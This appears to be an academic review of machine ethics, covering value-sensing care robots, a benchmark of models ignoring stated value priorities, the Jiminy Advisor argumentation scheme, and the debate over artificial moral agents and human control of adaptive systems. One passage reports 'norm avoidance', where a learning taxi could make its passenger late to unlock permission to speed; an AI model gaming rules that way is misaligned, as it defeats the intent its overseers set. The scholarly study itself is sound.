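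The appeal to consciousness also conflicts with the survey's clearest result, which was that respondents wanted to understand the robot's decisions and be able to change them. A written list of priorities would allow both. Yet Poulsen and Burmeister conclude that because an Attento is conscious, patients would probably be unable to examine or change how it makes ethical decisions.

In *Cybersecurity, value sensing robots for LGBTIQ+ elderly*, Poulsen, Fosch-Villaronga and Burmeister (2020) describe "value sensing robots", which adapt to a user's values within limits set by law, professional ethics and the duty of care. They call the design method values in motion design. They interviewed 17 older LGBTIQ+ Australians, several of whom feared hackers. In their example, a hacker learns from intercepted video that a user is secretly gay and tries to call with a blackmail threat. The robot has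 learned that this user worries about trust online, so it accepts calls only from trusted contacts.

The example of unknown callers is weaker than that of the knock at the door, because a robot that blocked unknown callers by default would protect every user, including those whose worries it had not yet discovered. Trust was classed as an intrinsic value in 2019 but is now one that the robot learns. A robot that records what its user cares about and fears also creates more data worth stealing.

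*Value sensitive design of social robots* (2025) draws on 33 interviews with older LGBT+ people, care professionals and robot experts, and identifies 16 values to guide designers. These values give a robot better starting assumptions about the community, but they may also lead designers to treat each person as typical of it. *Value sensing robots* (2020) had already found that "no special attention in care" was a key value for older LGBTIQ+ people.

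### Whether a robot follows the ordering it is given

Robots increasingly choose actions with vision-language models, which process images and text together. Such a model could read a patient's list but may not act on it. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten models used in robotics on 8,707 computer-generated household scenes, each with several reasonable actions that served different values. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy.

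Han and colleagues then told each model which value to put first. The models chose a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time when this was the value they served by default, but only 13% to 25% of the time when it conflicted with their default. Choosing at random would have scored about 20%. Failure to understand the actions explains only part of this poor performance, because even when models could correctly identify which value an action served, they followed the conflicting instruction in fewer than 30% of cases.

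An Attento could therefore correctly record that a resident puts privacy first and still come in. The models were mostly small, with two to eight billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest on their scenes, its score on conflicting instructions rose from 18% to 78%. It still failed to follow more than one in five of these instructions, in scenes much like those it had trained on.

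### Who answers for the robot's choice

Poulsen and Burmeister wanted patients and their robots, rather than designers, to make value trade-offs during care. But if the robot lets itself in and the sociable resident is humiliated, the robot cannot be held responsible, and it would be harsh to blame the resident for having said that visitors were welcome.

In the 2020 paper, Poulsen and his co-authors hold humans responsible for the user's safety. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), he argues that care robots should have only "limited moral freedom", making ethical decisions in predetermined situations where their decisions cannot cause physical or psychological harm. In the same paper, Susan and Michael Anderson, who build ethical machines, say that a machine's designers and builders should be blamed for its unethical behaviour.

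This seems right for the resident's case, because the designers made dignity adjustable and decided what evidence would justify moving it to the bottom of the list. The research agenda *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes designers' remaining work well. It proposes that, within limits set by law and safety, designers specify how a system acquires, updates and enforces people's ethical preferences, rather than the preferences themselves. Designers would then be responsible for the procedure even when they could not have predicted its result.

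Other people might share responsibility. A carer might have wrongly told the robot that the resident never minded visitors, or a manager might have ignored earlier complaints. To find out, an investigator would need a record of every change to the list, with its date and source. The four-stage process already collects that information, so keeping it would take little extra work, but the record would need protection because it would contain intimate details about the resident.

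## Reaching agreement among stakeholders by formal argument

Poulsen and Burmeister's care robot has no way to decide between a patient and her daughter when they want different things. Other devices affect parties who disagree more sharply. If a smart speaker records what sounds like a plan for an attack, the people who live with it, the company that made it and the state may each want it to do something different. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) describe a program that represents each party inside the machine and computes a recommendation from their rules. They named it after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience.

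In the approach of Liao and colleagues, a knowledge engineer asks each stakeholder in advance which situations are ethically sensitive and what the machine should do in them, for instance by having them fill in a table, because stakeholders can't be on call whenever a hard case comes up. The answers become that stakeholder's normative system, a set of formal rules that specify what is obligatory, what is permitted and what counts as what. The stakeholders need not share an ethical theory, or have one at all. Liao and colleagues do not want the machine to settle disagreements by majority vote, or by always putting the law above the maker or the user.

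If no rule applies, the machine follows its ordinary program. If every stakeholder's rules favour the same option, the advisor recommends it. For example, if a hospital's control system detects smoke and could either sound the fire alarm or alert the nurses' station, the advisor recommends the alarm if all the stakeholders' rules favour it. The advisor uses argument only when the rules conflict.

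### Norms, arguments and defeat

The rules, or norms, come in three kinds:

- A **regulative norm** creates an obligation in certain circumstances. If a device collects data about its users, it should protect their privacy.
- A **constitutive norm** is a "counts as" rule, like those in Dignum's version of the values hierarchy. Being a registered company in Norway counts as doing business legally there.
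- A **permissive norm** makes an exception to an obligation. A professional who owes clients confidentiality may break it if a client is a danger to others.

An argument starts from facts and applies norms until it reaches a conclusion. For instance, this speaker collects data, devices that collect data should protect privacy, and so this speaker should protect privacy.

One argument attacks another if its conclusion rules out the other's. The attacker defeats its target unless the target has higher priority, in which case the target defeats the attacker. Plain facts have the highest priority. Facts that depend on constitutive norms come before obligations, because an obligation doesn't change the facts. Permissions also come before obligations, because a permission is an exception to an obligation. Two obligations have equal priority, so they defeat each other if each rules the other out.

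An extension is a set of arguments that someone could reasonably accept together. Suppose argument *a* defeats *b*, and *b* defeats *c*. Nothing defeats *a*, so it stands and *b* falls. Then *c* stands too, because *a* has removed its only opponent. With an arrow for "defeats", a set *E* must meet two conditions:

1. No *x* and *y* in *E* have *x* → *y*.
2. If an argument *y* outside *E* has *y* → *x* for some *x* in *E*, then some *z* in *E* has *z* → *y*.

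Liao and colleagues mostly use preferred extensions, which are as large as these conditions allow. Arguments that defeat each other can produce several extensions, each a coherent position. There is a moral dilemma if the extensions contain obligations that conflict.

### Six norms for a smart speaker

The main example is a speaker that stores voice recordings. Its manufacturer is a registered company in Norway, and the data suggest a grave danger to society, such as one that could kill many people. The three stakeholders have supplied six norms.

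| Stakeholder | Condition | What follows | Kind of norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The manufacturer made the speaker | The speaker should comply with the law (L) | Regulative |
| Law | The manufacturer does business legally in Norway | It should comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation (G) | Regulative |
| User | The speaker collects data about users | It should protect their privacy (P) | Regulative |
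| User | The data indicate a grave danger | It should report the danger to the authorities (R) | Regulative |
| Manufacturer | The data indicate a grave danger | It should collect data without users' explicit permission (C) | Regulative |
| Manufacturer | The manufacturer is a registered company in Norway | This counts as doing business legally there | Constitutive |

The program also needs a list of which conclusions conflict. Liao and colleagues stipulate the following:

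- Protecting privacy and complying with the law rule each other out (P ↔ L).
- Protecting privacy and collecting data without permission rule each other out (P ↔ C).
- Complying with the GDPR and collecting data without permission rule each other out (G ↔ C).
- Collecting data without permission rules out complying with the law, but not the reverse (C → L).
- Protecting privacy rules out reporting the danger, but not the reverse (P → R).

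### From separate views to priority rules

The advisor looks for dilemmas at four levels, and can stop when it finds none.

If we consider each stakeholder separately, the law's only argument is L. Its GDPR norm has no effect yet, because the norm establishing that the company does business legally in Norway belongs to the manufacturer. The user has arguments for P and R, but P defeats R, so the user's position is to protect privacy. The manufacturer's position is C. Each position conflicts with the other two, which makes three dilemmas.

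The program now combines all the arguments and works out which defeat which. This gives two extensions, one containing C and R and the other containing P. Reporting returns in the first because C defeats P, which had excluded it. Two dilemmas have disappeared, but only because neither extension includes complying with the law (L), so a household might not consider them solved. C defeats L, and only P could remove C, but L and P cannot be in the same extension.

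When the stakeholders' norms are pooled, an argument can combine norms from different stakeholders. The manufacturer's constitutive norm establishes that the company does business legally in Norway, which triggers the law's GDPR norm and produces G. G defeats C and so also protects L. There are now three extensions: {L, R, G}, {C, R} and {P, G}. They contain five dilemmas, more than at any other level.

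The advisor has its own priority rules, which are norms that rank the stakeholders in particular circumstances. Because the speaker collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer. The user outranks the law unless there is a grave danger, in which case the law outranks the user. Here there is one, so L defeats both P and C. With P defeated, nothing defeats R, and G stands as well. That leaves a single extension, and the speaker should comply with the law, report the danger and comply with the GDPR, but neither protect the user's privacy nor collect data without permission.

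| Conflicting obligations | Each alone | Arguments pooled | Norms pooled | Priority rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and privacy | Dilemma | Solved | Returns | Solved |
| Law and collecting data | Dilemma | Solved | Returns | Solved |
| Privacy and collecting data | Dilemma | Persists | Persists | Solved |
| Privacy and reporting | None | New | Persists | Solved |
| GDPR and collecting data | None | None | New | Solved |
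| **Number of dilemmas** | **3** | **2** | **5** | **0** |

Pooling norms makes this case worse because the extra argument brings back one that had been ruled out, but pooling can also help. In a variant, Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR norm with a permission for companies doing business legally in Norway to leave users' privacy unprotected. The permission outranks and defeats the obligation to protect privacy, leaving only one extension. Without using any priority rules, the advisor then recommends complying with the law and reporting the danger.

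This result also requires the permission to defeat C, the argument for collecting data without consent. Liao and colleagues state that it does but give no reason. The defeat is surprising, since a permission to neglect privacy would seem to allow such collection. If the permission defeated only P, C would survive and defeat L, and the advisor would recommend reporting the danger and collecting data without consent.

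The priority rules create a technical problem because a ranking is itself the conclusion of an argument, and stakeholders can dispute the facts that trigger it. The program takes a candidate set of arguments, applies the rankings in it, recalculates which arguments are defeated, and keeps the set only if it is still an extension. A further condition makes it harder for stakeholders to raise their own rank. For example, if the law took priority in life-threatening situations and its avatar classified every loud quarrel as life-threatening, that classification would first have to survive the other stakeholders' objections without the ranking it would trigger.

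Stakeholders may prefer to stop at the earliest level without a dilemma, so that the advisor ranks the stakeholders only when necessary. A self-driving car may not have time to go past an early level, because the number of possible extensions can grow exponentially with each level.

### The explanation a user could get

The advisor can explain a recommendation by retracing the argument for it and showing how opposing arguments were defeated. If the user asks why the speaker contacted the authorities, the advisor can answer that the data indicated a grave danger and that the user's own norm calls for reporting such dangers. If the user asks why the speaker did not protect privacy instead, the advisor can explain that complying with the law defeated privacy, because the law outranks the user when there is a grave danger.

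Liao and colleagues think this suits ordinary people better than a formal proof of how the machine behaves, though a regulator might be able to read such a proof. They draw on research showing that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and expect one or two causes rather than all of them.

The explanation also shows, as the recommendation alone does not, that the duty to report dangers comes from the user's norms and not from the law in this example. Yet the user's norms alone would have put privacy first. A user who learned this could reasonably object that the advisor had used one of their norms against another. The program could identify the priority rule responsible but could not justify it.

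### The list of conflicts

All the stakeholders must use the same vocabulary and the same list of conflicting obligations, but they can disagree about how to classify a situation. For example, one may hold that a conversation counts as blasphemy and another that it does not.

In the smart-speaker example, the outcome depends on one entry in this list, which treats privacy and the law as incompatible. That entry is odd because the GDPR is a law that protects people's data, and it is odder still to recommend complying with the GDPR while leaving privacy unprotected. If the list treated privacy and the law as compatible and everything else stayed the same, L and G would still remove C at the final level, but nothing would defeat P any longer, so P would defeat R. The speaker would then comply with the law and the GDPR, protect the user's privacy and not tell the authorities about the threat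 to many lives. Liao and colleagues make each stakeholder responsible for its own norms, but they don't explain who should write the list.

### Who ranks the stakeholders

Liao and colleagues reject a single ranking of stakeholders for all purposes because people may never agree on one. Instead, each of their priority rules applies only in certain circumstances and is meant to favour the stakeholder with the most relevant expertise. But they take these rules as given, noting that the source will depend on the field of application. In the smart-speaker example, only the priority rules resolve the five dilemmas, so the outcomes depend on the choices of whoever wrote those rules.

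The same rules give a strange result on an ordinary day, a case that Liao and colleagues do not work through. With no sign of danger, the arguments for reporting and for collecting data without permission do not arise, and the only conflict is between privacy and the law. The user outranks the law in this case, so the advisor would recommend protecting privacy and complying with the GDPR, but not complying with the law.

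An earlier version of the design ranked values instead of stakeholders. In *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where the drug is illegal. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The arguments produced two extensions, one for calling the police and one against. With legality ranked highest, one method of comparing sets of values favoured calling the police, while another allowed either answer. Even an agreed ranking of values may therefore not settle a case until someone also chooses how to compare sets of values.

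### Situations that nobody foresaw

The advisor treats a situation as ethically sensitive only if it meets the conditions of some norm. If the speaker recorded signs that a parent was hitting a child and nobody had written a norm about this, the speaker would carry on as usual. Liao and colleagues accept this limitation and compare it with the law, which legislators amend when new dangers appear. The comparison holds for amendment, but judges can also interpret an old law to cover a new case, and the advisor cannot do this with its norms.

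The example also assumes that the data indicate a grave danger. A real speaker would have to infer this from sound, and it might have recorded a joke or a film. Liao and colleagues point out that stakeholders could use constitutive norms to argue about what counts as a danger. Even then, the program cannot represent probabilities, so it would have to treat a 5% chance of an attack as either a danger or no danger.

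### In what sense the stakeholders agree

Liao and colleagues call the result a moral agreement. "Agreement" here means that the program has found a set of arguments that can answer every defeat, or several such sets whose obligations do not conflict. No stakeholder has accepted the result. The user loses privacy and the manufacturer loses its claim to collect data, and either might refuse to accept this outcome.

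Choosing a method for selecting arguments also raises a version of Baum's problem of how to combine different people's views. Liao and colleagues could have used the grounded extension, the smallest set that contains every argument it defends. It is always unique and takes less work to compute. But for the smart speaker, the grounded extension contains no obligations, whether the program pools arguments or norms, so the advisor would find no dilemma and have nothing to recommend.

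### Why not settle the conflicts before deployment?

If the norms, the list of conflicts and the priority rules all exist before the speaker goes on sale, the stakeholders could apparently resolve their differences then. In 2019, Liao and colleagues replied that designers could do this by hand, perhaps painstakingly, for an implicit ethical agent, but not for an explicit one, which makes its own moral decisions. One of the main uses they later proposed for the advisor was to veto the actions of a machine with no moral reasoning. Their reply does not cover this use, because they classify such a machine as an implicit ethical agent.

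In an extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues give a better reason for keeping stakeholders' norms separate, which is that stakeholders can change during a machine's lifetime. If the speaker's owner moves to another country, for instance, an engineer can replace one legal system with another and leave the other norms alone. The program also records which stakeholder supported which decision, information that a single merged rulebook might lose.

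This is a good reason to store each stakeholder's norms separately, but it does not show that the machine must do the reasoning while it operates. The smart-speaker example depends on four facts, each true or false, so there are only 16 situations. Engineers could compute all 16 recommendations before release, show them to the stakeholders, and repeat the process whenever somebody's norms changed. Someone would then probably notice the odd advice for an ordinary day. With 30 facts there would be over a billion situations, and it would make more sense to compute recommendations as situations arise. Even then, stakeholders could review a sample in advance.

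### Later designs

Benoît Alcaraz (2026) raises further objections in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Leendert van der Torre, one of the advisor's designers. A manufacturer may have to disclose trade secrets or private agreements for its avatar to argue well, and its opponents could use this information against it, so stakeholders have a reason to reveal little. The advisor also judges actions before the machine takes them, without any way to handle uncertainty about their consequences, and needs a lot of computing power.

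Alcaraz's alternative uses the avatars mainly during training. A simulated taxi learns by trial and error, and after each move the avatars argue about whether a norm applied. For a norm that forbids stopping on the road, the taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt, and the police's avatar replies that the exemption doesn't hold if there is a parking space nearby. If the norm still applies after the argument and the taxi has broken it, the taxi receives a penalty. The taxi learns to predict both its reward and its violations. Alcaraz illustrates how it then chooses with the example of a passenger waiting near a parking space in a 50 km/h zone.

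| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi first rules out every action with more violations than necessary, then takes the most rewarding one left, so it drives at 50 km/h to the parking space. After training, engineers can remove the avatars to keep the stakeholders' information private, and reconnect them if investigators need to explain an accident.

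In a simulation on a ten-by-ten grid, the taxi quickly learned to avoid violations and earned close to the highest possible reward. This shows that a program can learn from arguing avatars, but the stakeholders were invented and had few norms. The basic version also counts all violations equally. If stopping on the road and speeding were the only options, the taxi would stop, because stopping earns a higher reward. Designers can add weights or a ranking of norms, but they then face the same choice as the author of the priority rules.

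Alcaraz also found that a machine may learn to exploit exceptions, a problem the thesis calls norm avoidance. For example, a taxi that is allowed to speed when its passenger is late could learn to make the passenger late. The thesis proposes ways to limit this in machines that learn by trial and error.

To avoid ranking whole stakeholders, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, compare the strength of particular reasons. They follow the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, for whom an action is permissible if it can be justified by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In their example, a household robot knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell another person, such as the smoker's partner. The smoker's privacy is a reason against telling, with a strength of 3. The partner's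 autonomy is a reason for telling, with a strength of 2, since knowing would help the partner make informed choices. The stronger reason wins, so the robot does not tell.

The program never adds reasons together, so ten people with reasons of strength 2 would lose to one person with a reason of strength 3. This protects individuals from a crowd with weaker complaints, but it also lets people gain by exaggerating. If the partner claimed a strength of 4, the robot would tell. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They expect designers to set the strengths or a program to infer them from context, which again gives much of the decision to someone other than the people affected. Their robot also reaches a verdict in one step, whereas two people who disagreed could question each other's reasons and change their minds.

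A conflict can also mean that a norm needs rewriting. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) proposes a way to decide which norms to keep, modify or remove, instead of accepting one side. The speaker's privacy norm might become a duty to protect privacy unless lives are at risk, which is probably closer to what the user meant.

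### Placing ethics in the whole system

All these programs work out what one machine should do. *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) argues that designers should instead specify the whole sociotechnical system, including the norms that hold among people and the agents that act for them, because ethical questions arise between people. It criticises even researchers who study systems of many agents for mostly analysing stakeholders' values to specify a single agent.

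Their approach uses what they call ethical postures. An individual posture describes how an agent responds to the values of others its actions affect. A systemic posture describes what the system as a whole should achieve, such as the greatest total welfare or the smallest gap between those whose preferences it satisfies and those whose preferences it does not. An agent can violate a norm, but the others can then sanction it and hold its user to account.

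Murukannaiah and colleagues give the example of software that decides how loudly a phone should ring. The stakeholders include the caller, the phone's owner, the people nearby and the library they are sitting in. An agent that always put safety before privacy might make the phone ring loudly for every call from a family member. Stakeholders could simulate this agent first and see that an owner who travels and attends many meetings would keep breaking the norms of the places they visit and face sanctions. They could then negotiate a different specification, with each offer and counteroffer covering the whole system.

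They also doubt that designers can learn people's values by asking them, since answers to hypothetical moral questions do not predict what people do. Agents should instead observe their users' choices and others' reactions. Values also depend on circumstances. A visually impaired man may want his agent to send pictures of his surroundings to friends when he travels alone, but not when he is with a friend he trusts. Liao and colleagues could represent this with two norms, but only if someone had thought of both situations.

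For the smart speaker, the wider view adds options that the six norms leave out. A person could review a recording before it reached the police, the police could have to delete false alarms, and the household could have a right to appeal. These measures might reduce the conflict between privacy and safety, and they would also protect people when the speaker made a mistake. The advisor, by contrast, can only choose among the obligations that its stakeholders supplied.

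However, Murukannaiah and colleagues set out a research agenda and had not built such a system. Someone would still have to choose the systemic posture, and maximising total welfare can leave a few people much worse off. Their proposal also distinguishes stakeholders who make decisions in the system from those who only have an interest in how it is specified. When a hospital transfers a patient, for example, the doctor and nurse are decision makers but the patient generally is not. Stakeholders like the patient would depend heavily on having a strong voice in the original negotiation.

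*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) addresses this problem with a formal model of how individuals' norms and values relate to those of a group, in which individuals can endorse the group's norms to different degrees. Drawing on discourse ethics, the model requires the group to consider the perspectives of people harmed by a policy. It also requires specific protection or help for anyone the group has recognised as vulnerable, a requirement based on care ethics. A household that its speaker wrongly reported would then have a claim to a remedy as well as an explanation.

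Even with a better system, the speaker itself would still have to decide whether to send a reviewer a recording that suggests an attack within the hour. A rule for that decision would have to weigh privacy against safety. The household, the manufacturer and the authorities could negotiate the rule in advance, and a program like the advisor could help them find where their norms conflict.

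## Whether designers should give machines moral reasoning

The Jiminy advisor and Poulsen and Burmeister's care robot both reason about norms or values while they operate. Several people who shaped VSD think designers should do the moral reasoning themselves. Many researchers in machine ethics reply that some machines will have to do part of it.

### Friedman and Kahn on responsibility

In the 1992 paper from which VSD grew, Friedman and Kahn argued that humans can be moral agents and that computers, at least as people then conceived of them, cannot. They reasoned that moral agency requires intentions and that a computer has none of its own, so the people who design and use it remain responsible for what it does. They concluded that a system should not reduce its users to mechanical roles in which they lose sight of what their actions mean, and that it should not seem to be an agent, for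 example by appearing to have wishes. One of their examples was APACHE, a program that helped doctors in intensive care decide when to withdraw life support. Doctors who routinely followed its advice might stop regarding the decision as their own.

Machine ethicists can accept most of Friedman and Kahn's argument. In the set of replies by Poulsen and colleagues, Susan and Michael Anderson agree that their ethical machines lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible, and they count this as an advantage. An eldercare robot could weigh a patient's wishes against a doctor's instructions without being answerable for the result. Designers can therefore accept Friedman and Kahn's case against blaming a machine and still give it moral rules to compute with.

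Their warning about machines that pose as agents is harder to answer, because a robot that gives moral reasons sounds like an agent. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, cite evidence that people treat robots as morally responsible even when the robots clearly are not. They would settle responsibility by regulation or convention. Users of self-driving cars might pay a compulsory tax or insurance premium to cover the harm the cars cause, and owners might bear part of the blame, as dog owners do even though they can't fully control their dogs. Such rules would help accident victims but would not stop a doctor from deferring to a program.

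### From dangerous situations to moral machines

Van Wynsberghe's care-centred method leaves moral choices to designers, and she later attacked the alternative directly. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, define an artificial moral agent as a robot that reasons morally about a situation without real-time human input, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety. In Moor's terms, it is at least an explicit ethical agent. They examine the reasons that machine ethicists had given for building such robots and reject them all. The core of the case they oppose is roughly this:

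1. Machines will work in places where their actions can harm people.
2. Designers cannot foresee every situation that will arise there.
3. Safety features, a restricted workplace or a human decision-maker will not always be enough.
4. A machine could reason about such situations well enough to improve the outcome.
5. So designers should give some machines moral reasoning.

Some machine ethicists have argued that moral machines are inevitable because machines will work where they can do harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins accept that machines will work in such places. But they reply that almost any device can cause harm, if only by leaking its owner's data, so the same reasoning would make kettles and fridges moral agents. They add that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. For example, a program called Corti listens to emergency calls, where lives are at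 stake, and helps the operator decide what to do by estimating from the caller's breathing and speech whether a heart attack is likely.

The philosopher Fabio Fossa objects that Corti proves little because it only advises. The question of whether to give machines moral reasoning arises when a company automates a whole task that requires moral judgement from people. Society can then forbid the machine, ignore the moral side of the task, or try to build a machine that responds to it. Formosa and Ryan give the example of emergency braking, where a car has no time to consult anyone. They grant that a toaster needs no moral reasoning and that a technology's being inevitable is not in itself a reason to build it. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who has built experimental ethical robots, agrees with the critics that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable and doubts that it is wise to use them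 outside the laboratory.

### Whether safety is enough

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people have always dealt with dangerous products by making them safer or restricting where they may be used. Lawnmowers have blade guards, lift doors have sensors, and people normally keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. If the aim is to prevent harm, designers should build safe robots and call them "safe" rather than "moral", because the word "moral" encourages users to believe that the robot cares about them.

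Formosa and Ryan answer that a machine can be as safe as possible and still face a choice that safety does not settle. They describe three kinds of case:

- **Inaction allows harm.** A safe robot will not knock you into a river, but it will not pull you out either.
- **One person's safety conflicts with another's.** A robotic triage nurse may have too little medicine for everyone who needs it.
- **Safety conflicts with another value.** A patient may refuse medicine that would help.

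In all of them, moral reasoning by the machine is justified only if handing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. Fossa adds the case of a physically weak but mentally competent patient who decides to stop eating. A robot that kept feeding her without injuring her would break no safety rule, yet many people would say it wronged her.

These cases show that designers who think only about safety will overlook other values, but they do not yet show that the machine itself needs moral reasoning. A designer could decide beforehand that the robot must never feed a patient who refuses food, and the robot could follow that rule without representing autonomy or dignity. Alejandro Rosas expects that machines with general knowledge will one day need moral reasoning, but he says the programmers of 2019's care robots could apply the moral principles themselves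 and give the robots only rules that connect facts with actions.

Formosa and Ryan imagine a car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number because this maximises happiness. They class it as a very simple artificial moral agent. But a programmer could delete every reference to happiness and keep the instruction to choose the lane with fewer people, and the car would drive in exactly the same way. German rules from 2017, quoted in *Machine Ethics* by Winfield, Michael and colleagues, would also seem to rule this car out, because they prohibit offsetting victims against one another.

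Moral reasoning in the machine therefore has a purpose only where situations vary too much for designers to write a rule for each. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would respond by restricting the machine's surroundings. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this harms no one because the program can only play Go. Robbins later called the general idea envelopment. A dishwasher, for instance, works inside a closed box, so it can't hurt anyone nearby. To envelop a self-driving car, a city would have to build roads with special signs and markings and keep pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers off them.

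Formosa and Ryan object that this would leave people exposed to more dangerous human drivers everywhere else. A car might also break down inside the zone, or an animal might get in. Envelopment seems to suit a robot vacuum, which can stay on one floor and switch itself off when a guest arrives. It doesn't work for a robot that helps a patient out of bed, because the robot is there to help the very person whose behavior is unpredictable.

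### Whether a machine could reason well enough

Some enthusiasts have claimed that machines would reason about morality better than people do because they are impartial, consistent and never tired. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask what "better" means. Consistency is an advantage only if the machine's judgments are correct. The claim that machines know more about morality assumes that moral truths exist and that people can discover them, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. If a machine produced a moral truth that no human had discovered, people would have to take it on faith.

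The Andersons try to avoid the problem by having a program learn a principle from cases in which ethicists agree on the right action. They want to keep machines from acting on their own where ethicists disagree. In a small test of their program GenEth, which analyses ethical dilemmas, five ethicists judged its decisions in several areas of application. Winfield and colleagues report that the ethicists' agreement with it ranged from 75% to 100%. The most contested area was whether a health worker or robot should accept a patient's decision about treatment or try to change the patient's mind. This is close to the refused medicine in Formosa and Ryan's list, the case that best illustrates the need for moral reasoning, but the Andersons' rule might forbid a robot to act alone in that case.

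Formosa and Ryan argue that a machine can sometimes do better than a human even if no one has settled the nature of moral truth. A driver with a fraction of a second to react acts on instinct, while a computer might have time to take moral considerations into account. That is an advantage only if the computer considers the right things and weighs them sensibly, because a car that followed a bad principle could do more harm than a driver who panicked.

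They also reply to the objection that people will never agree on one ethical theory. Humans make moral decisions despite disagreement, and in some fields, such as medicine and war, they broadly agree on many principles. They think the remaining disputes are about how to build moral machines, not whether to build them. Value-sensitive design gives a reason to doubt that these questions can be separated so easily, since stakeholders who cannot agree on how a machine should decide may reasonably prefer that it not decide.

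If machines became good at moral reasoning, people might lose their own moral skills by relying on them. Poulsen compares this worry to Socrates' complaint, in Plato, that writing would make people forgetful, and expects it to prove equally unfounded. Formosa and Ryan take the worry more seriously, especially for care work, but note that a single machine in a laboratory would not cause people to lose these skills.

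### Trust, misuse and research

Machine ethicists also offer reasons that do not depend on any particular dangerous situation. One is that people would trust moral machines more. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find this inconsistent with the argument from unpredictability, because people would then be trusting a machine on the ground that nobody knows what it will do. Formosa and Ryan accept that moral reasoning could reduce trust as well as increase it. A plain bomb explodes when it lands, but a weapon with ethical constraints might not explode if it detected a child, so a soldier would find it harder to predict. Winfield notes that nobody had tested the claim in the field. He thinks an elderly person would come to trust a care robot by asking it questions such as what it would do if she fell, and finding over time that it behaved as she expected.

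Another reason to give machines moral reasoning is that they could then stop people from misusing them. Critics respond with the example of a car that will not start because its breathalyser has detected alcohol, when the driver is a woman fleeing a violent partner. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car without moral reasoning cannot take her danger into account at all. Poulsen wants care robots to reason about values, but he agrees with the critics about the breathalyser. He argues that its whole purpose is safety, and that it would be dangerous if its own reasoning could override that purpose.

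In a second example, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Erica Neely says the right response depends on what the robot is for. A robot that serves only as an extra pair of hands should bring the wine, just as a mechanical grabber picks up whatever its user reaches for. A care robot that the person has accepted for the sake of their health should probably refuse, unless the person is dying and comfort matters more than health. Most of this reasoning concerns the robot's purpose and the person's consent, which a design team can establish before the robot arrives.

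The risk of misuse is also a reason not to build moral machines. Winfield and a colleague showed that changing part of one line of code could turn an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one. The robot's ethical rules took up only a few lines, so a hacker would know exactly what to attack.

Building machines that reason morally may teach people something about ethics. The Andersons say that their medical program revealed a principle that was implicit in experts' judgements but that nobody had stated. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that ethical theories have little to do with how people reason, so programming one reveals little about human morality. Even if the Andersons are right, their argument supports researching such machines, not selling them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask only for a moratorium on commercial robots said to have ethical reasoning skills. In 2019, Winfield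 called this demand premature because commercial development had not begun.

Together, the replies refute a blanket rejection of moral machines, but they support building them only when a machine must act before a human can, situations vary too much for fixed rules, and people broadly agree on what would be right.

### Van de Poel's argument for controlling change

Van de Poel reaches a conclusion close to van Wynsberghe and Robbins's by a different route. He is concerned with systems that adapt after their release, and he argues as follows:

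1. How an adaptive system will behave depends on later events that designers often cannot know about and that may not yet be determined.
2. Design for values makes designers more careful, but more care does not remove this uncertainty.
3. Moral reasoning in the machine will not solve the problem, because machines are far from having the necessary moral abilities.
4. Even a machine that had them would be a more complex system, and complex systems tend to produce more surprises.
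5. So people should control how the system changes, instead of relying on the initial design or on the machine's own judgement.

Van de Poel adds that if responsible AI required moral machines, the right response would be to halt AI until they existed. The claim about complexity draws on studies of accidents in tightly coupled technologies, where a small fault in one part spreads quickly to others. The claim is plausible for a machine that reasons freely about its own development, but less convincing for a small program that can only veto actions, like one version of the Jiminy advisor, because a veto can also remove surprises. The safeguards van de Poel proposes would also add complexity, so he cannot object to complexity in itself. He argues more convincingly that additional machinery should leave people more able to intervene.

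His proposal adapts the idea of meaningful human control from the debate about military drones, where it means that people should make decisions to kill with adequate information and time to reflect. He applies it to how a system changes over time. The values that preserve this control are meta-values, which govern how the system may change, unlike ordinary design values such as privacy, which govern what the system does to people.

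Reversibility means that people can undo a change in the system. Van de Poel suggests that the system save versions of itself at intervals so that its operators can restore an earlier one. He does not ask that every consequence be reversible, which would be impossible.

**Transparency** here means that people can find out how and why the system changed. They need this to choose which version to restore and to prevent the same change from happening again. Operators may have an explanation for each decision and still not know why the system decides differently than it did last month, so important systems need both kinds of explanation.

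**Accountability** requires that someone answer for the changes. Van de Poel says less about this, but in practice it might mean that a named person approves an update, watches for bad effects and has the authority to withdraw it.

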